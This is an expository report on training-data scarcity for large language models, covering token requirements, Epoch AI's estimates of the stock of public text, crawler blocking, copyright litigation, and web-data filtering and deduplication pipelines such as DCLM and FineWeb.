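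The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so they do not settle whether the 20-to-1 rule should count total or active parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes its training as almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal, at about 22 tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters. Counting only the active ones gives about 400 tokens per parameter, or 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. GPT-4's reported figures are above the ratio at 46 tokens per active parameter, but below it at 7 tokens per parameter when all 1.8 trillion are counted.

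The number of tokens needed for a full step beyond GPT-4 depends heavily on whether we count active or total parameters. Twenty tokens per active parameter gives 82 trillion, as before. Twenty per total parameter, in a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, gives about 350 trillion. Researchers do not agree on which count to use. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), for instance, uses about 20 tokens per active parameter in its experiments. It also finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when text is repeated, so the design that saves the most compute may also be the one that most needs fresh text.

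### What developers have disclosed

Some developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish the size of their training sets. Besides Llama 3, Villalobos and colleagues list DBRX, another 2024 model, with 12 trillion tokens. The largest figure here is for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained them on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, including some synthetic data.

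| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 | 6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023, unconfirmed) | 13 trillion | 280 billion | 46 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 15 trillion | 405 billion | about 40 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 15 trillion | 37 billion | about 400 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
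| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | about 36 trillion | 3.3 billion | about 11,000 | 7 × 10²³ |

Overtraining is normal, and it is most extreme in small models, where each extra token takes less compute. Villalobos and colleagues note that the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the one with 70 billion at only about 10 times. All the open models in the table used far less compute than a full step would, so they show how much text a developer could assemble rather than how much a run of that size would use.

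Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are nearly three times GPT-4's reported total and a little under half of the 82 trillion needed for the full step. At 20 tokens per parameter, they would support a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times GPT-4's compute. A developer could also use them for the full hundredfold increase in compute by training a larger model, with about 4 tokens per parameter. By the re-fitted formula, this model would perform as well as a compute-optimal one trained with 86% of the compute, if the text were as good as the text used to fit the formula. But it would need over 9 trillion active parameters, and generating each token would take about 90 times as much compute as with the 100-billion-parameter model in Pope's example.

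## How much text exists, and how much may be used?

Whether anyone could find the 82 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal full step depends on how much text exists. The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024. They now estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

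### From web pages to training tokens

The estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Google does not publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it using 100 words, from very common to rare. For each word, they measured the share of pages containing it in RefinedWeb, a large set of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google gives. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in RefinedWeb and Google lists 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

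The researchers estimated the size of Google's index using Google's programming interface, which gives about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, so the index could be half as large as they think. They also considered whether their sample contains too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%. If that estimate is right, the web could be at most 2.25 times as large as they calculated.

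An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. This gives 1,750 tokens per page, or about 440 trillion tokens for 250 billion pages. The published figure is 510 trillion, presumably because it comes from combining whole ranges of values instead of multiplying the medians.

Villalobos and colleagues next assume that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough for training. Finally, they allow for several epochs, which multiplies the stock by up to five. If 20% of the text is good enough and repetition triples the stock, 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion.

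In that example, only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct text. As with Nesov's estimate, a stricter filter would change the answer. If it kept 3% of the text instead of 20%, about 15 trillion tokens would remain, and even five epochs would yield only about 75 trillion, short of the 82 trillion needed.

The estimate also assumes that a developer can collect everything in Google's index. Common Crawl has only about 75 billion unique web addresses, or about 130 trillion tokens at the same length per page. (Nesov's 240 trillion came from a pool that still contained duplicates.) A fifth of 130 trillion is 26 trillion, so a developer who relied on Common Crawl alone would need about three epochs to reach 82 trillion.

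### When would the text run out?

Villalobos and colleagues compare this stock with two equally weighted projections of how fast training sets will grow. One continues the historical trend. The other starts from a forecast of the largest training run companies will be able to afford each year and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, a single training run uses the whole stock in 2028. Epoch AI gives an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032. A run that uses the whole stock would take about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of a full step beyond GPT-4.

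Overtraining brings the date forward. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a training run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use the full stock in 2027. With 100 times as many, the stock would have been fully used in 2025. In Epoch AI's simple model of costs and revenues, overtraining by any factor up to 100 could maximise a company's profit, depending on how much more people use a better model.

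Models could still improve after that date. Epoch AI calculates that if training text stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters could eventually improve a model as much as increasing compute about a hundredfold with enough text, before the loss levels off.

### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) originally forecast much earlier dates in *Will we run out of ML data?* They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They defined quality mainly by source: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and web pages that had passed a test of usefulness, such as upvotes. To estimate the total amount of high-quality text, they added up the text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these made up 30% to 50% of a good training set. This gave a total of about 9 trillion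 words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens.

Two results from 2023 increased estimates of the text available for training. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections. Since there is far more web text than curated text, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can train on the same text for several epochs without losing much performance, which increased the usable supply by another factor of two to five.

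Training sets passed 10 trillion tokens by 2024, about when the original forecast said they would. They then kept growing, because developers were using web pages that the 2022 estimate had not counted. Villalobos and colleagues had predicted demand fairly well but had been wrong about which text would be useful. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens depends on the same kind of judgment, so it could also be much too high or much too low.

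### Is there enough for a full step?

The table compares 300 trillion tokens with what different training runs would need. A second full step takes ten times as much text as the first.

| Training run | Tokens needed | Share of the 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One full step, 20 tokens per parameter | 82 trillion | 27% |
| One full step, 200 tokens per parameter | 258 trillion | 86% |
| One full step, 2,000 tokens per parameter | 816 trillion | 272% |
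| Two full steps, 20 tokens per parameter | 816 trillion | 272% |
| Two full steps, 200 tokens per parameter | 2,580 trillion | 860% |

One compute-optimal step fits within the stock of text even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 100 trillion tokens. A step trained with 200 tokens per parameter fits within the central estimate, but only if the developer uses each good text two or three times. More extreme overtraining does not fit. A second step fits only if the true stock is near the top of the range.

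These figures count active parameters. If the 20-to-1 rule should count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, one step takes about 350 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate.

### Is the forecast on track?

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again put the stock at 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens, but suggested it could run out sooner, stating that public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". Epoch AI still expected developers to have enough data to keep scaling until 2030, as long as either synthetic data or images, video and audio prove useful.

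Published training set sizes roughly agree with the forecast. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion a year later, 2.4 times as many. *AI in 2030* puts the long-run growth at 2.7 times a year, while Epoch AI's table of training sets gives 3.7 times. Starting from Qwen3, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027 at the slower rate and at the end of 2026 at the faster rate. Both dates are near the early end of the forecast.

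OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025, may have been trained on far more text than Qwen3. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for it, but that figure seems to be inferred from the compute. OpenAI disclosed only that it had used "trillions of tokens" and that training had taken 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Because the model has only about 5 billion active parameters, that much computing could process an enormous amount of text. But the compute does not indicate how many of the tokens were repeated or written by other models. If most of the chip time went into reinforcement learning, the pretraining set was much smaller than 150 trillion tokens.

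Compute was growing at about the expected rate too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the level at which the text runs out, in about mid-2028. But some of this compute now goes into reinforcement learning, which needs little human text. According to *AI in 2030*, reasoning training for the model DeepSeek R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to generate trillions of tokens.

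Based on these figures, the forecast is on track, or its median date is slightly late. But Epoch AI's table ends in August 2025, and the leading companies do not publish the size of their training sets, so nobody outside those companies can say how close their 2026 models came to using all the available text.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 300 trillion tokens are public text. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the size of other kinds of data, but warned that many of the figures are very rough. They converted images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens.

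| Kind of data | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | about 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | over 1 quadrillion |
| Email | about 625 trillion a year |
| Books, scientific papers and public code | about 3 to 6 trillion |
| Images | a few hundred trillion |
| Video | about 1 quadrillion |
| Astronomy and genomics data | about 1,000 quadrillion |

The figure of 760 trillion tokens for closed platforms shows how rough these estimates are. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit and divided each total by the site's share of web traffic. They included Reddit, which is open, as a check. The resulting estimates for the whole category ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3 quadrillion, based on Facebook, and the 760 trillion is an average.

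Adding closed platforms and messages could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because demand grows so fast. No single company could get all of this text, since competing companies own the platforms. Training on private messages would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote them. The researchers expect social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages, and nobody has measured the quality of messages well.

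Books, papers and code matter more for their quality than their quantity. The range in the table follows from the 2022 estimate, and even its upper end is less than a tenth of the text needed for a compute-optimal full step.

Video is plentiful, but its value for a language model is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, the same as one photograph. Speech contains at most 4 or 5 tokens a second, so the total is far smaller if only the speech is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor counted only speech, which is why they expected so little from YouTube. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought images and video would not change their conclusions much. A year later, *AI in 2030* suggested that images and video might multiply the public stock by ten or more, but only if training on them improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does. It also notes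 that models were still worse at answering simple questions about pictures than questions in text.

New writing will not close the gap quickly. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to grow by about 7% a year, while training sets more than double. Google's index has shown no clear growth over the past decade, although more people are online. Old pages disappear (between 2% and 16% of links break each year), and Google may also drop pages it considers less valuable.

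Developers could, in principle, pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is nearly 90 trillion tokens, just enough for a compute-optimal full step, but wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes more sense to pay experts for small amounts of text that models particularly need.

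### Websites that block AI crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save what they find. A site can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers are not required to obey this file, although those of the major search engines do.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for the public training sets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies to reconstruct each site's rules month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as restricted if it completely barred the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive. Restricted sites held about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news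 sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

A loss of 5% to 7% makes little difference to the total, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. The loss among the largest and best-maintained sites is more serious because it would lower the quality of the text developers can use. Longpre and colleagues expect training sets that respect robots.txt to contain less news and forum discussion, and more text from shops and organisations.

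Developers face different limits. In the most important part of C4, 25.9% of tokens came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 1.0% for Google Search. Terms of service restricted much more text than robots.txt did, covering 45% to 55% of all tokens in the three training sets. Most crawlers ignore these terms, though site owners might be able to enforce some of them in court.

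Blocking has continued, but later studies count websites instead of tokens, so their figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most popular sites in August and September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% entirely barred OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.5% Common Crawl's crawler and 9.1% Anthropic's. Some 4.0% also barred Google Search, so part of this blocking is unrelated to AI.

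A new rule in robots.txt does not remove copies that a crawler has already made. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a set of images and captions from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that name Common Crawl's crawler. It suggests that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had saved their pages. Blocking therefore affects new text more than old text.

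A site that uses the file to refuse AI training may also disappear from search results, because more than a third of identified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes (*terms.txt*, 2026). Some crawlers evade the rules. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare documented that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared one.

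Many sites now use software that detects and blocks bots. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) visited 10,000 websites with automated browsers and could not load the normal page on 7% to 15% of them. Bot detection caused 82% of these failures. The study was about research tools, but AI crawlers that load pages the same way would face the same defences.

### Copyright and licences

Most recent writing is under copyright, including most of the public web. In the United States, AI companies argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors such as whether the copier makes something new from the work and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

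The first two judges to consider AI training on this point disagreed in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, held that companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company but warned that training could often be illegal because a flood of machine-written works might hurt the market for human ones.

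Anthropic downloaded pirated books and agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that a judge approved on 20 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 works. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement sets no precedent, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

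A sample of about 300 books that Villalobos and colleagues analysed averaged about 140,000 tokens each. At that length, the 482,000 works hold less than 70 billion tokens, under a thousandth of what a full step needs. Anthropic is paying about two cents a token to settle a piracy case, and 82 trillion tokens at that price would cost about $1.8 trillion. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can instead buy a copy of each book. At an assumed $20 each, a million books would cost $20 million and provide about 140 billion tokens.

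The most important news case is still open. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other publishers have joined the case. In September 2026 the US government filed a brief supporting OpenAI. The brief, which is only advisory, called AI training "extraordinarily" transformative. In early November, publishers with claims to 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

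Even at 2,000 tokens each, those works would total only about 22 billion tokens. The larger risk for developers is that higher courts might reject fair use for training in general. The same reasoning could then apply to blogs, forums and most other web pages, and developers would have to license this text from millions of owners or do without it.

Large companies already license some text. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes David Buttle, founder of a coalition of publishers, as saying that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. Such deals can weaken the fair use argument because they show that a market for the text exists. They also favour rich companies. For example, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found news sites that barred all the popular AI crawlers except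 the one belonging to a company with a licence.

Internal documents from the Times case suggest that chatbots may also reduce the supply of new writing. Digiday reports that Microsoft found click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. A Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would hurt both the web and the company's models. Publishers who lose readers have less money to pay for new articles, and a court ruling that training is fair use would not bring those readers back.

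## How much of the raw web is good enough, and who decides?

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on. The best-known public pipeline keeps less than 2%. It comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), a project that gave researchers the same 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl so that they could compare ways of selecting training text. The project's own selection, DCLM-Baseline, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal full step beyond GPT-4 needs 82 trillion, more than 20 times as many. How serious this gap is depends on what the pipeline discards and whether another developer would use it.

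### From web page to training text

Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML, the code that browsers turn into a visible page, so a developer first has to extract the text without the menus and adverts around it. Extraction programs differ a good deal in how much text they keep. In *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried two of them on 13 snapshots, the separate copies of the web that Common Crawl publishes. jusText produced 29% more high-quality text than Trafilatura. Most pipelines also ignore the PDF files in the crawl. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* recovered about 3 trillion tokens from these, nearly as much text as DCLM-Baseline contains.

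DCLM then applies rules modelled on RefinedWeb's. One removes pages that a small program scores as unlikely to be in English. Another removes pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases. A third requires at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which appear in almost any English paragraph but not in a list of product codes. The page about bread passes all three.

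Next comes deduplication. DCLM finds and removes repeated passages using a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text it has already processed. If 100 other sites have copied the explanation of why bread rises, this step should remove most of the copies.

Finally, a quality classifier scores the remaining documents. DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast program that classifies documents by the words and short phrases they contain. The researchers trained it to tell good text from random web pages, using about 200,000 documents of each. The good text consisted of instructions with answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, most of them written by GPT-4, and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM keeps the 10% of documents that look most like the good text.

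The page about bread would probably score well, since it answers a question in plain language. A poem or a football report would probably score lower, even if it were well written. No step in the pipeline checks whether a page is true.

### What the percentages mean

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text these steps remove. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and applied three of the rules to it separately, then all the RefinedWeb-style rules together, then the full pipeline. The last column of the table applies the percentages from the sample to the whole pool.

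| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Equivalent for 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | 68 trillion |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% | 109 trillion |
| Stop-word rule only | 50.4% | 121 trillion |
| All RefinedWeb-style rules | 13% | 31 trillion |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 5 trillion |

The real DCLM-Baseline is smaller than 5 trillion tokens, at 1.6% of the pool. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference. Mohri and colleagues point out that a larger sample contains a larger share of duplicates. Two copies of the same page are unlikely to both end up in a sample of 670 million tokens, but the full pool contains both.

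The rules also overlap, so many pages fail several at once. A Japanese page, for instance, fails both the English test and the test for English stop words. If the first three rules worked independently, they would leave only 6.4% of the text, but all the rules together leave twice that much.

The English test accounts for nearly three quarters of everything the full pipeline removes from the sample. Some of the text it rejects is gibberish or computer code, but much of it must be ordinary writing in other languages, which is useless only to a developer who wants an English-only model. The 28.2% is lower than the 45% of Common Crawl that is in English, perhaps because a tokenizer designed mainly for English splits words in other languages into more tokens.

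DCLM's full pipeline keeps about 7% of the text that passes the English test. This share is a better measure of how strictly DCLM filters for quality, although the rejected text still includes duplicates.

### Are duplicates worthless?

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) looked at duplicates most closely in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Working at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, they built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering rules left 36 trillion tokens of English. They then searched for near-duplicates with MinHash, which computes short fingerprints from the five-word sequences in each document and groups documents whose fingerprints match. Their settings aimed to catch documents at least 75% similar.

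Removing near-duplicates across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, compared with 20 trillion when they were removed only within each snapshot. Penedo and colleagues had expected the more thorough method to produce better training text, but a model trained on 350 billion tokens of that text did little better than one trained on text with none of its duplicates removed.

To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. Thorough deduplication had kept 31 billion tokens of it and removed 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the text they had kept. The model trained on the removed text was better. The text they had kept contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, probably because they had processed the newest snapshot first. A good page that stayed online for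 ten years was kept in its latest copy and removed from the 2013 snapshot, which left only text that didn't appear in later snapshots.

Some copies are still worth removing. Zyphra, an AI company that makes its own datasets, found that the largest groups of duplicates are usually repeated adverts, licence templates and similar material. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from cutting down groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of an ordinary page can do harm. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. After they applied some further rules, FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens.

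The sizes of public datasets therefore overstate how much distinct text they contain. Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens would remain after thorough deduplication. By that estimate, a single training pass over the dataset includes the average passage almost four times.

Su and colleagues also deduplicated English Common Crawl thoroughly, using 99 snapshots, and got 4.4 trillion tokens of all quality levels, close to Penedo's 4 trillion. By Epoch AI's method, Common Crawl should contain about 12 trillion tokens of good English text (130 trillion tokens, of which 45% are in English and a fifth of those are good enough). Each deduplicated collection is about a third of that size, even though it includes poor text. Epoch AI counted unique web addresses, but different addresses often lead to nearly the same text. Training four times on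 the whole of the larger collection would use less than 18 trillion tokens. A developer who wants 82 trillion therefore has to use other languages, collect pages that Common Crawl misses, or find other kinds of text.

### Who decides what counts as good?

The developers decide, mostly by choosing examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* tested how much this choice matters by training fastText classifiers on different sets of examples, keeping the 10% of text that each classifier ranked highest, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. Each model's score was its average on 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. The mixture of instructions and Reddit explanations gave 41.0, Wikipedia articles gave 35.7, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to gave 34.7. Wikipedia was a worse guide to useful training text than the mixture, although many people would call it better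 writing than Reddit posts.

The researchers also asked people to judge documents. Filters that agreed more closely with the human judges did not reliably produce better models, so a developer cannot decide which documents are good enough to train on just by hiring careful readers.

Penedo and colleagues let a language model decide instead. They asked Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. To stop it from favouring highly technical pages, they told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge. Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have been very expensive, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its scores. Even the classifier took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips to process 15 trillion tokens.

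Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3 on a five-point scale, which left the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so lowering the threshold by one point roughly quadruples the supply of "educational" text. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge, where stricter filtering helped, and other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

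The two classifiers mostly disagree about which pages are high quality. Su and colleagues ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated highly, both chose only 10.1%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier alone chose 35.4%, and the DCLM classifier alone chose 54.4%. If quality were a single property that both measured well, the overlap would be much larger.

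Simple filtering rules also discard good text. When Su and colleagues applied the usual rules, they lost 18.1% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. They got better results by applying the rules only to low-scoring text. A model trained on data filtered this way scored 57.5% on the MMLU exam, compared with 55.5% for a model trained on data filtered without the rules.

They then combined three classifiers, including DCLM's, and gave each document the highest of its three scores. This raised the share of text they counted as high-quality to 25%, from 11% with the DCLM classifier alone. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each to see whether the extra text was worse:

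| Classifier | Share of text rated high-quality | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| Three combined | 25% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

The combined filter kept two to three times as much text, and the model trained on it was at least as good. The 25% it kept is also in the middle of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. But that is 25% of English text after deduplication, while DCLM's 1.6% is a share of the whole crawl. Much of the apparent disagreement about how much of the web is usable comes from measuring against different totals.

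### What filtering buys at a fixed budget

DCLM allowed fair comparisons of training text because everyone used the same training methods and the same 53 tests, on models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters. The organisers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mainly from DCLM-Baseline, and it scored 64% on MMLU. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, scored 6.6 points lower and used more compute than the DCLM model. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train as the DCLM model.

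Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46%. It needed 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion with Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test.

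Su and colleagues compared finished datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, with 73% from the dataset being tested and the rest from a fixed mixture of books, papers, code and other sources. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 42.9% on MMLU, and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 53.4%. The full Nemotron-CC dataset led to a score of 53.0%, but it had about four times as much distinct human text as DCLM-Baseline. A smaller selection of its best material raised the score to 59.0%. A model had rewritten nearly half of the text in that selection, so filtering accounted for only part of the gain.

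These results date from 2024, and the datasets have since become starting points for others. IBM's GneissWeb filters FineWeb further and keeps about 10 trillion tokens. Models trained on it score 2.7 points higher on average over 11 benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb. Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025, uses a classifier trained to recognise text that has improved models in experiments, so its developers rely less on their own idea of good writing.

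In all of these comparisons, the developer has more text than the training budget covers. If the budget is 350 billion tokens and the pool has 15 trillion, the developer can discard nine tenths of the pool and still have more than enough. A developer who needs 82 trillion tokens cannot be so selective, and these comparisons don't show whether strict filtering still helps at that size.

### Better data or better models?

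*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog essay, argued that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, the improvement in what models can do with a given amount of compute. It described 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of bigger models and more data, but noted signs that changes in model design were starting to matter more. Patel and Han tested the idea in September 2026.

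For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the last was Ultra-FineWeb. The researchers paired old recipes with new corpora and vice versa, using five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried different model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens.

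They could not compare the models by loss because the training texts were so different, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier. For example, if a new corpus allows a model to reach a certain score with a tenth of the compute, its multiplier is 10.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had a multiplier of 12.0, or about 1.5 times a year, and six years of better recipes had a multiplier of 3.7, or about 1.2 times a year. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of progress were largely independent. They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a formula that added a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores.

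The multipliers cannot be multiplied together, however. Their product is 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and corpus to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. Both totals are well below the more than 700 times in six years implied by a widely cited estimate of 3 times a year for all software progress in pretraining. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap, including that some improvements only help large models and that other benchmarks would have given different numbers.

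The experiment's small scale is the main reason for caution. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than even the 2019 corpus contains. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of choosing better text when there was more than enough of it, and could not show how much strict selection would hurt a model when text is scarce.

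Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so poor text crowds out useful material, while a large model may be able to absorb a lot of poor text and still learn what is valuable. Strict filtering would also force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. They think the recipes are undervalued for a similar reason. Much of the work on model design made it possible to train very large models without the process breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear as an efficiency gain in tiny models.

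Their other caveat is that this progress may not last. Most of the corpora they compared are different selections from the same Common Crawl, so the progress since 2019 came largely from better selection, while the stock of text grew much more slowly than demand. They describe this as using up a finite resource, because a developer can only improve the selection so far. If most progress in pretraining has come this way, it will slow down unless developers find or make new text. The experiment did not test synthetic data. AI may speed up the remaining work on selection, though. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the observation that automated researchers could discover many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

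### The risk of tuning filters to benchmarks

In nearly all of this work, "better text" means text that produces higher benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues started with more than 50 statistics about documents, turned them into 16 candidate filters and kept the three that raised the average score most. They picked their benchmarks partly because small models gave steady results on them. This is a sensible way to run experiments, but the filters favour text that helps with whatever those benchmarks test.

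Developers also have to trust that results from small models will hold for large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) tested this using 25 datasets and three runs of each model. When two datasets were compared, results from models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. That is useful for choosing between filters, but about one in five predictions was wrong after only a sevenfold increase in size.

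A filter can remove text that is useful for some purposes. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, contains a larger share of text about education and history and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. When Penedo and colleagues tested models trained on each dataset, the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting text from ordinary web pages, Reddit and Twitter. Someone building a tutor would therefore prefer FineWeb-Edu, but FineWeb might well be the better choice for a system that reads customer complaints.

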